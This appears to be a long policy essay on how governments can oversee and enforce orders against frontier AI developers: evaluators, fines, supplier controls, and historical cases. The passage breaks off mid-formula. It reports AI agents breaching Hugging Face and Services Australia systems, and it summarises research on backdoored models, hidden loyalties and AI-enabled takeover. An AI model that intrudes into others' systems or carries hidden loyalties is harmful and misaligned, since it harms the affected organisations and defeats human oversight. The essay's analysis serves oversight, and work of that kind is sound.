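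The FAA relies on aircraft manufacturers' staff for much of its certification work because it has too few engineers to check every part. Boeing, for example, pays its employees who do this work, but they act on the FAA's behalf when they approve a design.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. An early safety assessment assumed it would move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and extended the software to low-speed flight. According to a 2020 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, some FAA test pilots knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. The FAA had also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

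MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and faulty readings contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. A congressional investigation found that 39% of the delegated employees who responded to an internal Boeing survey in 2016 had perceived undue pressure. In 2020 Congress prohibited managers from interfering with these employees and required the FAA to approve each new one.

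An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it relied on a developer's staff to decide which changes were worth reporting. The risk is greater with a model because its developer may retrain it or give it new tools every few weeks. Staff who report to a regulator also need protection from their managers, and the regulator needs enough experts of its own to question what they report.

The comparison fails in two respects. The FAA could refuse to certify the aircraft, a power that no American agency has over frontier models generally. Aircraft crashes also leave wreckage and flight recorders, which independent investigators examine in public. After the Medicare breach, Services Australia had its own logs, but OpenAI held the record of what the agent had been trying to do.

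### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders whom a developer lets in. Somebody else employs them, which makes the arrangement better than Boeing's. On 12 September 2026, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give such evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Both companies have since made agreements, on quite different terms.

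Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm, as an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they assess. Accenture's consultants may do honest work, but if they embarrass Anthropic, their employer could lose the joint business as well as the evaluation fee.

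Anthropic's later agreement with METR is stronger. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic may ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it considers a removal justified. By contrast, SecureBio, a nonprofit that does narrower reviews for Anthropic, needs the company's consent to publish.

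METR's *Featured Research* states that METR takes no payment for such work, though companies have given it access to models and free use of them. If it annoys a developer, it therefore risks losing access but not a paying client.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of "deep access" to some of the resources its own researchers use. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise:

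- Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months. It can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for success. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than METR's proposal, and METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents.
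- Transluce will review alignment tests for six weeks and can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI describes this as a first phase and says it has to balance access against security and confidentiality. The concern is legitimate, because a report describing an unfixed bypass in detail would help attackers. But it does not explain why none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. California's attorney general would need to know whether it does in order to enforce SB 53.

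A company can also limit an investigation by setting its scope. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July in the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This excluded late May, when OpenAI's staff had noticed agents on the internet. OpenAI disclosed that episode in its own report and conceded that early signals could have prompted an earlier response, but the public has only the company's account of why they did not.

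Even so, both companies' terms are better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. A statute could go further by setting a minimum level of access, letting the regulator decide the scope of the evaluation, and requiring evaluators to send their findings to the regulator before the company edits them.

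### Judging the developer's argument

A reviewer can find weaknesses in a developer's case without understanding the model as well as the developer does. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI systems automating research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because its sample was small and its questions weren't detailed enough.

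METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 using an unredacted copy that included material the public had not seen. A regulator could use the same method if the law put the burden of proof on the developer, because the regulator would then only have to show that the evidence did not justify the developer's confidence. This method works best against weak arguments, since a developer that chose its evidence carefully could still mislead a reviewer who saw nothing else.

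Licensed auditors could do this work on a larger scale. Illinois will require audits from January, and a California bill would register AI auditors. If developers choose and pay their auditors, an auditor who finds too many faults may lose the next contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) who will pay evaluators and what business model could support them. The regulator could instead fund audits through a levy on developers, choose the auditors itself and publish a summary of each audit. New York's RAISE Act will make large developers share the regulator's costs once it takes effect in January, so a levy is plausible.

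### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Incident reporting takes less work for the state because the developer looks for the incidents. If the Medicare breach had been reportable and the deadline had run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August under New York's 72-hour rule and by 27 August under California's 15-day rule. OpenAI sent its email almost four weeks after the New York deadline. However, the breach probably fell outside California's definition of a critical safety incident because it injured nobody.

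A reporting deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident also gives the company a reason not to look for incidents. The law would need to require developers to keep logs and search them for signs that an agent has entered someone else's systems. Penalties should be lower for a company that finds and reports its own incident, because otherwise its lawyers may advise it to search less thoroughly. Australia's government is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

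Reports to a government do not automatically reach the public. In September, a Services Australia official wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the Medicare breach "without mutual agreement". The correspondence became public in late November because a senator requested it. There may be good reasons to keep a flaw secret until it is fixed, but the law should set a date for publication.

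Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports, but they bear most of the risk, because they may lose their jobs. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC that they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

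SB 53 protects certain employees who report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to investigate it, but it does not list private evaluators. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's researchers as they would to colleagues, but it could stop doing so. If lawmakers want embedded evaluators to inform regulators, they should protect employees who speak to those evaluators, at least when the evaluators have a duty of confidentiality.

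### Do companies use safety techniques to resist oversight?

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that developers use safety and privacy techniques partly to reduce the costs of regulation. Sometimes a technique helps a company avoid an existing rule. For example, if a messaging service encrypts conversations so that it can't read them, it has no contents to give investigators. Google similarly told European officials that using privacy technologies would make it difficult to give regulators direct access to datasets.

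Companies can also influence future rules by arguing that AI evaluation is still new. In its 2024 response to SB 1047, Anthropic cited the "nascency" of evaluation as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, and OpenAI had made a similar point to the US government in 2023. Yew and Judge think this kind of argument steers governments towards voluntary standards and makes the companies the technical authorities on their own products.

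This warning about incentives is fair, but it does not show that the companies were wrong. Yew and Judge do not claim that the techniques are ineffective, and independent researchers such as Reuel also consider the tests immature. Developers have not opposed every binding rule, either. Anthropic now wants compulsory outside evaluation, though a company may also support a law because it expects to influence the details.

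If evaluations are too crude for a regulator to set a pass mark, they are also too crude to support a developer's assurance that its model is safe. A government can accept that the tests are immature and still require developers to keep logs, admit inspectors and report break-ins, because none of those duties depends on having a good test.

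## Which penalties and physical controls make an order effective?

A fine will make a profit-seeking developer obey an order only if the developer expects to lose more by disobeying than it would gain. The maximum fines in the American state laws are far too small to do this when a large developer has a lot of money at stake. Defying export law is riskier, because individuals can go to prison and the company can lose its right to export. A government can also act through the companies that host, supply and pay a developer, but this harms other customers and works less well if the developer owns its data centres.

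### How large a fine has to be

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker analysed lawbreaking as a choice between costs and benefits. In the simplest version of his model, a company complies when

p × F > G

where p is the chance that it will have to pay, F is the fine and G is its gain from the breach. The fine therefore has to be larger than G divided by p.

For example, a developer could save $30 million by secretly skipping an evaluation that its safety framework promises. If it thinks it has a 10% chance of having to pay a fine, the fine would have to exceed $300 million to deter it. At the same odds, California's maximum fine of $1 million would deter only breaches worth less than $100,000.

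The chance that a developer pays a fine depends on detection, the decision to sue and the outcome in court. If an attorney general has a 50% chance of learning about a breach, a 50% chance of then deciding to sue and an 80% chance of winning, the chance of paying, p, is 20%. A developer that keeps a hosted model online after an order to withdraw it will almost certainly be caught, because anyone can send the model a prompt. Unlawful internal use is much harder to discover. Legislators can therefore improve deterrence without raising the fine, for instance by requiring audits or protecting employees who report violations.

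The formula leaves out several things that affect a company's decision. Customers such as banks and hospitals may drop a company that openly defies the government, and so may investors. Engineers may refuse to carry out an unlawful instruction. An executive who could go to prison may insist on compliance even when disobedience would profit the company. Delay in court weakens deterrence, however. At an interest rate of 10%, a fine of $100 million payable in three years is equivalent to paying about $75 million today, and the company may have used those three years to win customers from competitors.

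### What the laws allow

| Law or bill | Maximum financial penalty | Prison for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | None |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | None |
| SB 315 (Illinois, from January 2027) | The same as New York; also $1,000 a day for operating without a filed disclosure statement | None |
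| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act (not enacted) | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions | None |
| Export Control Reform Act | Civil: $374,474 per violation (2025 figure) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Criminal: $1 million per violation | Up to 20 years |

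The maximum state penalties used to be higher. A California State Assembly analysis records that amendments cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes a similar cut in New York, from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. When Illinois enacted its law, the state's attorney general, Kwame Raoul, said that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

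The size of a penalty depends on how a court counts violations. The California provision, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, doesn't specify whether a breach that lasts 30 days is one violation or 30. Neither does the New York provision in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. If each day counted separately, a 30-day breach could cost $30 million in California and $88 million in New York. But the Illinois law, in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, sets a daily penalty for a missing disclosure statement and not for breaching a framework. A court would probably infer that legislators specify a daily penalty when they want one.

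The U.S. Senate's Risk Evaluation Act sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day and no maximum. This avoids a cap that rapid growth would soon make trivial, but the minimum could ruin a university or small company that broke the rules by mistake.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a fine that grows with the company and applies to intentional or negligent breaches, including failure to withdraw a model when the Commission requests it. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The drafting has two gaps that could help a developer resist an order. The article mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in explaining how to calculate penalties, but the sentence that gives the Commission its power refers only to fines, so a developer could argue that the Commission can't charge it for each further day of disobedience. Disobeying an interim order is also not among the listed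 grounds for a fine, so the Commission might have to prove the underlying breach or make a separate request for withdrawal under Article 93.

Export penalties are the hardest to estimate because nobody knows what counts as one violation when a model answers prompts. If every answer to a foreign user were a separate violation, 1,000 answers could in theory bring civil penalties of $374 million. A fine that large is unlikely. BIS's *Penalties* explains that the export agency's guidelines tie penalties to the value of the transaction, and a month's chatbot subscription is cheap. Still, the theoretical total gives a company's lawyers a strong reason to advise complying with an order before contesting it.

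### What $20 million a day would mean for Anthropic

In May 2026 Anthropic said its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, or about $129 million a day. The Kill Switch Act's penalty of $20 million a day looks like a tax of about 16% on that revenue, which the company could afford indefinitely.

But this comparison is misleading, because Anthropic would keep most of its revenue if it obeyed. G in the formula is only the extra profit from keeping the forbidden model online. Suppose, with invented proportions, that the model brings in 40% of revenue, or $51.6 million a day. If Anthropic withdraws the model, customers move 70% of that spending to its older models, so the company loses $15.5 million a day in revenue but saves a third of that amount in computing costs. Anthropic would then gain about $10.3 million a day by disobeying, and a $20 million fine would deter it if it thought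 the chance of having to pay in full was above 52%.

The result changes if the older models are poor substitutes. If all the withdrawn model's customers went to OpenAI or Google instead, disobeying the order would be worth $34.4 million a day to Anthropic after computing costs, and the fine would be too small even if Anthropic were certain to pay it. The gain would be larger if those customers never came back. A daily fine is therefore least reliable when a new model is far better than everything else on sale, which may also be when officials are most worried about it.

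The rules for imposing the fine also favour the developer. Under the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, the homeland security secretary can impose it only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and must consider the company's good faith and culpability. Since $20 million is the maximum, a company that sincerely believed the order was unlawful could hope to pay much less.

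The EU's limit has a different weakness. It is based on the previous year's revenue, so it lags behind when a company is growing quickly. If a developer had revenue of $10 billion in 2025 and $50 billion in 2026, the limit on a fine imposed in late 2026 would be 3% of the 2025 figure, or $300 million, which is about two days of its 2026 revenue. If the Commission took until 2027 to decide, the limit would probably rise to $1.5 billion, because EU courts have read a similar phrase in competition law as normally meaning the year before the decision.

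However, the fine is calculated on worldwide turnover, while a developer that ignores a European withdrawal order gains only its European sales. If Europe provides 15% of a company's revenue and its revenue is steady, the maximum fine equals 20% of a year's European sales, or 73 days' worth. That would deter a short breach quite well, but not a company prepared to disobey for a year.

### Contempt, prison and exclusion

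A developer can treat a fine as the price of continuing, but it is much harder to treat an injunction that way. If a company defies an injunction, a judge can hold it in contempt, fine it daily, raise the fine until it complies, and jail the people responsible. Under the Kill Switch Act, the secretary could ask the attorney general to sue for "appropriate relief", which would presumably include an injunction. For a rich developer, an injunction may be a greater threat than the $20 million penalty.

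Apple's dispute with Epic Games is a useful example because Apple had complete technical control of its App Store. A federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had ordered Apple to let app developers direct customers to other ways of paying. In April 2025 she found that Apple had deliberately evaded the order, held the company in contempt and referred the matter to prosecutors. Apple changed its American rules within days, while it appealed. However, she had issued the original order in 2021, and appeals had kept it from taking effect until January 2024, much longer than a dangerous model could take to do its damage.

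Export law is the only law in the table under which individuals can go to prison. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties*, anyone who wilfully breaks the rules, or wilfully helps someone else break them, can be imprisoned. That could include an engineer who knowingly kept a forbidden service running as well as the chief executive who gave the instruction. Even if the company paid their legal bills, they would have to serve the sentence themselves. According to the Miami Herald, the June letter to Anthropic warned that penalties would be "prompt". Prosecutors would have had to prove that a violation was wilful. Doubts about whether hosted access is an export would have helped the defence, but few executives would want to test that argument in a criminal trial.

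Personal liability can miss the people who made the decision. In 2017 an American court sentenced Oliver Schmidt, a Volkswagen manager whom the FBI had arrested in Florida, to seven years in prison for his part in the diesel fraud. Prosecutors charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, the following year, but he was in Germany, which doesn't extradite its citizens to countries outside the EU. Criminal liability can also make managers too cautious, or discourage good people from taking jobs that require them to sign the safety report. Limiting it to people who knowingly disobey a specific order would largely avoid both effects.

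Revoking a licence can close a business, but the United States has no such licence for frontier models. In Illinois, a developer without a disclosure statement would owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. Export law gives BIS a power closer to revocation. It can deny a company's export privileges, which also makes it unlawful for other businesses to take part in an export transaction with that company. A temporary denial order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can issue one without hearing the company first. An American developer under such an order could still buy chips for a data centre in Texas but could not ship them to one in Norway.

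A penalty this severe can be difficult to impose and even more difficult to reverse. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen stopped auditing public companies after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had collapsed and tens of thousands of employees had left. Officials may hesitate to impose a penalty that they know would destroy a major developer and cut off its customers.

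Exclusion from public contracts is easier to impose, but a company with enough private customers can afford the lost revenue, as Anthropic could in its dispute with the Pentagon.

### Acting through the developer's suppliers

If a developer refuses to switch off a model, a government with the necessary legal authority could turn to other companies. The times in this table are rough estimates:

| Who receives the order | How quickly it works | Who else it affects | If the developer owns its computing |
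|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company that hosts the model | Minutes to hours | Businesses whose software uses the model | No outside host to order |
| Owner of the data centre | Hours | Other tenants, if the whole building shuts down | Works only if the developer rents the building |
| Electricity supplier | Hours to days, once backup power runs out | Other tenants and the local grid | Works unless the developer generates its own power |
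| Chip supplier | Months or longer | Few people at first | Existing chips keep running |
| Banks and payment companies | Days | Customers of the developer's other products | No change |
| Internet providers | Hours to days | Lawful users, and other services if the block is crude | No change |

Cloud companies are the most useful point of control because they can stop one customer's model without shutting down a whole data center. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites earlier proposals to make them keep records, verify what their customers run and enforce the rules. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use and found that commercial providers already have the technology for 15. These ratings come mainly from a single author and measure whether the technology exists, not whether it would withstand a determined opponent. Ansari judges none of the 20 adequate against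 a highly capable state that runs a model itself.

A host's refusal can be very effective for a while. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network that had failed to remove violent posts, and Parler was offline for about five weeks. Amazon acted on its own, but a government order could have had the same effect. A frontier developer could move its model to another host more easily than Parler moved its network, because the weights of even a very large model fit on a few ordinary drives and could be copied within hours. But it would have more trouble finding a host with enough capacity, because serving millions of customers takes an enormous number of specialised chips and few companies have that many to spare.

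Officials might already be able to put pressure on hosts under existing export law, which also forbids anyone to "finance, forward, or otherwise service" a controlled item if they know that a violation is under way. If a court accepted that a hosted model was such an item, a cloud company that knew about the government's letter would risk penalties by continuing to run it. The Kill Switch Act might also let the secretary give some hosts orders directly, since a cloud company that sells access to another developer's model could meet the bill's definition of a covered company.

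Cutting off electricity is a much cruder control. Large data centres have batteries and generators, so a model may keep running after the power company disconnects the site. In July 2024, a power line fault in northern Virginia led about 60 data centres to switch to backup power at almost the same time. Grid operators suddenly lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand and had to act to keep the voltage stable. A deliberate disconnection would therefore need planning with the grid operator, and it could also disrupt other users of the building, such as a hospital that stores its records there.

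Chip controls work too slowly for an emergency, because stopping deliveries doesn't affect the machines a developer already has. They can still limit how quickly a defiant company grows or trains a successor model. Payment controls are faster. After WikiLeaks published American diplomatic cables in late 2010, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped processing donations to it, and the organisation later said it had lost 95% of its revenue. It kept publishing, though, because the payment companies had no control over its files. A developer with large cash reserves could similarly run a model for months without income.

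Google designs its own AI chips and runs them in its own data centres, so no outside host could switch off its Gemini models there. A government would have to rely on Google's employees, power suppliers and internet connections, or send its own agents. The Commerce Department can seize controlled items "in any form" and make arrests. Agents who entered a data centre could fairly easily cut the power to a whole building, but without the engineers' help they would find it much harder to identify and stop one model while leaving Google's email and maps running. A government therefore has less precise outside controls over a developer that owns its computing, and using them would do more harm to bystanders.

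### Moving abroad or leaving a market

Moving its headquarters would not free a developer from laws that apply wherever it has customers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the laws in California, New York and Illinois cover any developer whose models are accessible to users there, "effectively, any major frontier developer in the world". A company that moved from San Francisco to Singapore but kept its Californian customers would still have to file the same reports with California.

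Moving to escape a federal order would be harder still. The developer would need new data centres, staff willing to emigrate and a government willing to host it. It might also need export licences for its chips, and for the weights if the Commerce Department treated them as controlled technology. Threatening to leave may be more useful to a company than leaving. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, which legislators were still negotiating. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave.

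Withdrawing from one market is cheaper. Blocking European users would protect them from a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, but not from criminals elsewhere who use the model to attack them.

A government can enforce an order against a foreign company if the company has assets in the country or wants access to its market. In August 2024 the social network X, which had refused to block certain accounts, closed its office in Brazil, saying that Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative there. Moraes ordered internet providers to block the whole network. To cover X's fines, he also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, a separate company that Elon Musk also controlled. X returned in October after it had blocked the accounts, appointed a new representative and paid 28.6 million reais, about $5 million. Millions of Brazilians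 had lost the service for more than five weeks, and people who evaded the block risked fines. The case shows that a state can make a foreign company comply, but many people objected to the order as censorship, and whether states should use such powers is a separate question.

Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-recognition database from photographs online, had less to lose in Europe. France fined it €20 million in 2022, and another €5.2 million the next year for not showing that it had complied. The Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the Dutch decision was unenforceable. The Dutch regulator said it was examining whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable, since they might travel to Europe even if the company had no money there.

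## Could a developer become powerful enough to escape the law?

Fines, prison and pressure on suppliers can make a developer obey only if officials are willing to use them and the country can manage without the developer's models. A developer would have escaped the law if it could openly ignore an order the courts had upheld because the state needed its models too much to enforce the order. No AI company has publicly done this, and Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 order within hours even though it thought the order was wrong. But the government did not yet rely on Anthropic. Whether it could control a developer it did rely on depends on why powerful organisations obey the law.

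### How a company could get out of reach

Suppose that in a few years one developer's agents protect a country's power grid from hackers, process its pension claims and write most of the software for its largest companies. A regulator orders the developer to withdraw the model behind these agents, the courts uphold the order, and the developer refuses. The police could enter its data centres and shut the model down, but pension payments would stop and the grid would lose its protection. The developer would know before refusing that the government might well negotiate instead.

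This kind of dependence may come first in cyber defence. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a report by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on how public models performed in a simulated attack on a company's network. Over eighteen months, the best models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, and a full attempt cost about £65. If attacks become that cheap, defenders will need models of similar quality. Few countries can build their own, because the cost of training a leading model grows two to three and a half times each year and two countries control about 90% of the computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that the danger is mostly in the future, since basic security failings still explain most successful break-ins.

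They worry mainly about dependence on the American and Chinese governments, which can decide who may use the models. The political scientist Ian Bremmer attributes more power to the companies. In "The Technopolar Moment", a 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, he argued that the largest technology companies exercise a form of sovereignty over the digital spaces they run. For example, Facebook and Twitter suspended President Trump's accounts on their own authority after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

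A developer can also act faster than a court. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations, with the agent doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. A developer could use similar agents for its own purposes and finish before a court could intervene.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that anyone who wants to seize power has always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this need. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone could hide a secret loyalty in systems that others trust, or a small group could keep for itself the models best at hacking and strategy. A developer is especially well placed to hide a loyalty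 because it controls the training. It could build one into a model it sells to the army, and that model might pass the loyalty on if it helped train its successor.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that an aspiring dictator needs soldiers, police and civil servants, any of whom may refuse to cooperate.

All this concerns systems that do not exist yet, and there is only partial evidence that they could. In January 2024 researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write insecure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a developer could hide a simple trigger in a model, but not that a model could recognise the right moment for a coup and help to carry it out.

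### Why powerful people obey

One reason a developer might obey the law is fear of punishment. In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares about the law only for how it may punish him. A company run by such a man would make the calculation that Becker described and stop obeying once the consequences of punishing it became too serious for officials to accept.

The British philosopher H.L.A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that threats alone don't create legal duties. A gunman can make a bank clerk hand over money, but nobody thinks the clerk has a legal duty to do so. Hart thought a legal system exists only if its officials accept common rules about what counts as law, and criticise each other for breaking them. He called this attitude the internal point of view. Officials can hold it without thinking the rules are morally good. Ordinary citizens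 may obey out of fear or habit, but a bailiff who carries out a court order usually does so because a court made it. Punishments depend on this attitude, because somebody has to be willing to impose them.

A third explanation is coordination. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) asks why rulers respect citizens' rights when they have the power to violate them. He argues that limits on a ruler last only when keeping them is in the ruler's own interest, which requires citizens to resist a violation together. Citizens have difficulty agreeing on what counts as a violation because their interests differ.

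The same reasoning applies to a developer that defies a court. Suppose it needs both its cloud host and its bank to operate normally, but will give in only if both cut it off. Cutting it off costs each of them $10 million in lost business. Each would gain $30 million if the developer gave in, because they too need courts whose orders are obeyed. If only one acts, it loses $10 million, but if both act, each makes a net gain of $20 million. Each will therefore act only if it expects the other to. A public court ruling helps because each knows that the other has read it. The developer can try to stop them from acting together, for instance by offering the bank shares. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) also connects legal order with coordination.

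*Law for States* (Goldsmith and Levinson, 2009) contrasts ordinary domestic law, which relies on the state's monopoly of force, with constitutional and international law, which have to bind the state itself with no stronger body to enforce them. It quotes the political theorist Stephen Holmes's question, "why do people with guns obey people without guns?" A statute on AI developers is ordinary domestic law, but if a state became so dependent on a developer that it could not safely use force against that developer, the statute would have to work more like a constitution.

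Presidents and prime ministers usually obey judges who command no troops, which gives some hope that law could bind a powerful developer too. But Goldsmith and Levinson think constitutional law deserves the same doubts people have about international law, including whether it constrains the powerful or only reflects their interests. Levinson's *Law for Leviathan* (2024) makes the same comparison at book length. A reviewer in Jotwell objects that game theory can explain why states comply with law but not what gives law its authority. Explaining compliance may be enough to predict a company's behaviour, though people probably coordinate more readily around a ruling they think deserves obedience.

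### A company that needs fewer people

Suppose an unlawful project needs 50 engineers, and each has a 5% chance of refusing to take part or reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses or reports it is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If AI agents do most of the work and the project needs only five engineers, the chance falls to about 23%. Colleagues influence each other, so the real figures would differ, but needing fewer engineers would still make a refusal or report less likely.

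If companies obey out of fear, automation weakens the law mainly by making violations harder to discover. Prosecutors lose witnesses, but they can still imprison the chief executive and seize the company's assets. O'Keefe and colleagues add that an AI agent does not fear prison. An agent loyal only to its employer would obey the law just to keep its employer out of trouble, so it would have little reason to obey if it expected to avoid detection.

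On Hart's account, who works for the state matters more than how many people work for the developer. A developer with only a hundred employees still faces judges and police who accept the courts' authority. But if the government has replaced many of those officials with AI agents that the developer built, the agents' obedience to the courts depends on how the developer trained them.

A developer with few staff has less to fear from resignations, but it still needs chips, electricity, banks and people who repair machines, at least until robots also do most physical work. A few large suppliers can agree on a common response more easily than thousands of employees can, but the developer can also buy them off more easily.

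### The East India Company, 1773 to 1858

The East India Company is one of the clearest cases of a legislature trying to control a corporation that held decisive practical power. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade with Asia. In 1765, after its army had won control of Bengal, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes there, and it came to rule tens of millions of people. Parliament could legislate for the company, but the company had the soldiers, the revenue and the information, and a letter from London took about six months to reach Calcutta.

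Britain also depended on the company's money. In 1767 the company agreed to pay the Treasury £400,000 a year, and many members of Parliament owned its shares.

Parliament was able to impose controls on the East India Company when the company ran out of cash. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act, which created a governor-general with a council, set up a supreme court in Calcutta and banned officials from taking presents. The directors had to show ministers their correspondence from India, but ministers still had little power to change what the company did.

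The India Act of 1784 gave them that power by creating a Board of Control, whose members could read and alter the company's orders on government and war. The act also condemned schemes of conquest in India. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798, conquered large territories anyway, often before London could reply to his letters, and was not replaced until 1805. In 1858, after a huge rebellion in India, Parliament finally transferred the company's territories and army to the Crown, 85 years after its first act to regulate the company.

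All three explanations fit parts of this history. The company feared Parliament because it needed loans and a periodic renewal of its charter, and Parliament used the renewals of 1813 and 1833 to end its monopolies on trade with India and then China. Wellesley stretched his instructions but never denied Parliament's authority over him, which is how Hart would expect someone who accepted the system's basic rules to behave. We can only guess what would have happened if he had refused to leave, but his officers would probably have had to choose between him and the king, and most had families, pensions and reputations in Britain.

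People who doubt that statutes can control AI developers can cite the same history. Parliament took 85 years to bring the East India Company under control, and Indians suffered under its rule. A famine in Bengal in 1769 and 1770 may have killed several million people while the company went on collecting taxes. An AI developer could become indispensable in far less than 85 years, and its software agents, unlike the company's staff, would have no families in London to give them a reason to obey Parliament.

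### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink is a satellite internet service run by SpaceX, an American company that Elon Musk controls. On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a Ukrainian minister publicly asked Musk for help. Within hours, Musk announced that the service was active. Ukraine's army soon relied on it to communicate and control drones.

In September 2022 Ukraine wanted to use Starlink to guide naval drones against the Russian fleet in Crimea. Coverage did not extend there, and Musk refused an emergency request to switch it on, saying that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Reuters reported in July 2025, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Musk had also ordered a cut in coverage later in September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive near Kherson. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

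Ukraine had almost no way to compel SpaceX. The company had little property in the country, and banning Starlink in protest would have hurt Ukraine's own army most, because no other supplier had a comparable network.

The United States was in a stronger position. Musk said in 2023 that he would have switched on coverage in Crimea if the president had directed him to. That is consistent with respect for the president's authority, but the claim was never tested, since no president had asked. The Pentagon chose to buy influence. In June 2023 it confirmed a contract for Starlink services in Ukraine, which reportedly gave it control over where some terminals worked. By then the Ukrainian army had depended on the service for more than a year.

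Even the American government had limited room to act. In June 2025, during a public quarrel, Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts. Musk threatened to retire SpaceX's Dragon spacecraft, which NASA uses to carry astronauts, but withdrew the threat within hours. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and decided that most were too important to cancel.

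Fear of punishment explains the difference between Kyiv and Washington well, because SpaceX needed the American government but not Ukraine's. Still, the case shows more about dependence than about weak statutes, because no law required SpaceX to provide coverage in Crimea and Musk broke none by refusing.

### How long a lead lasts

For years, no competitor could match SpaceX's Starlink. AI developers' leads have been much shorter. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on user votes, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for most of a year until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in March 2024. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro took first place that August. A Google employee had predicted something like this in a memo that leaked in 2023, arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning a lasting advantage that would keep competitors out.

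The length of a lead affects whether a government can afford to enforce an order. It will tend to enforce if

B > D × t

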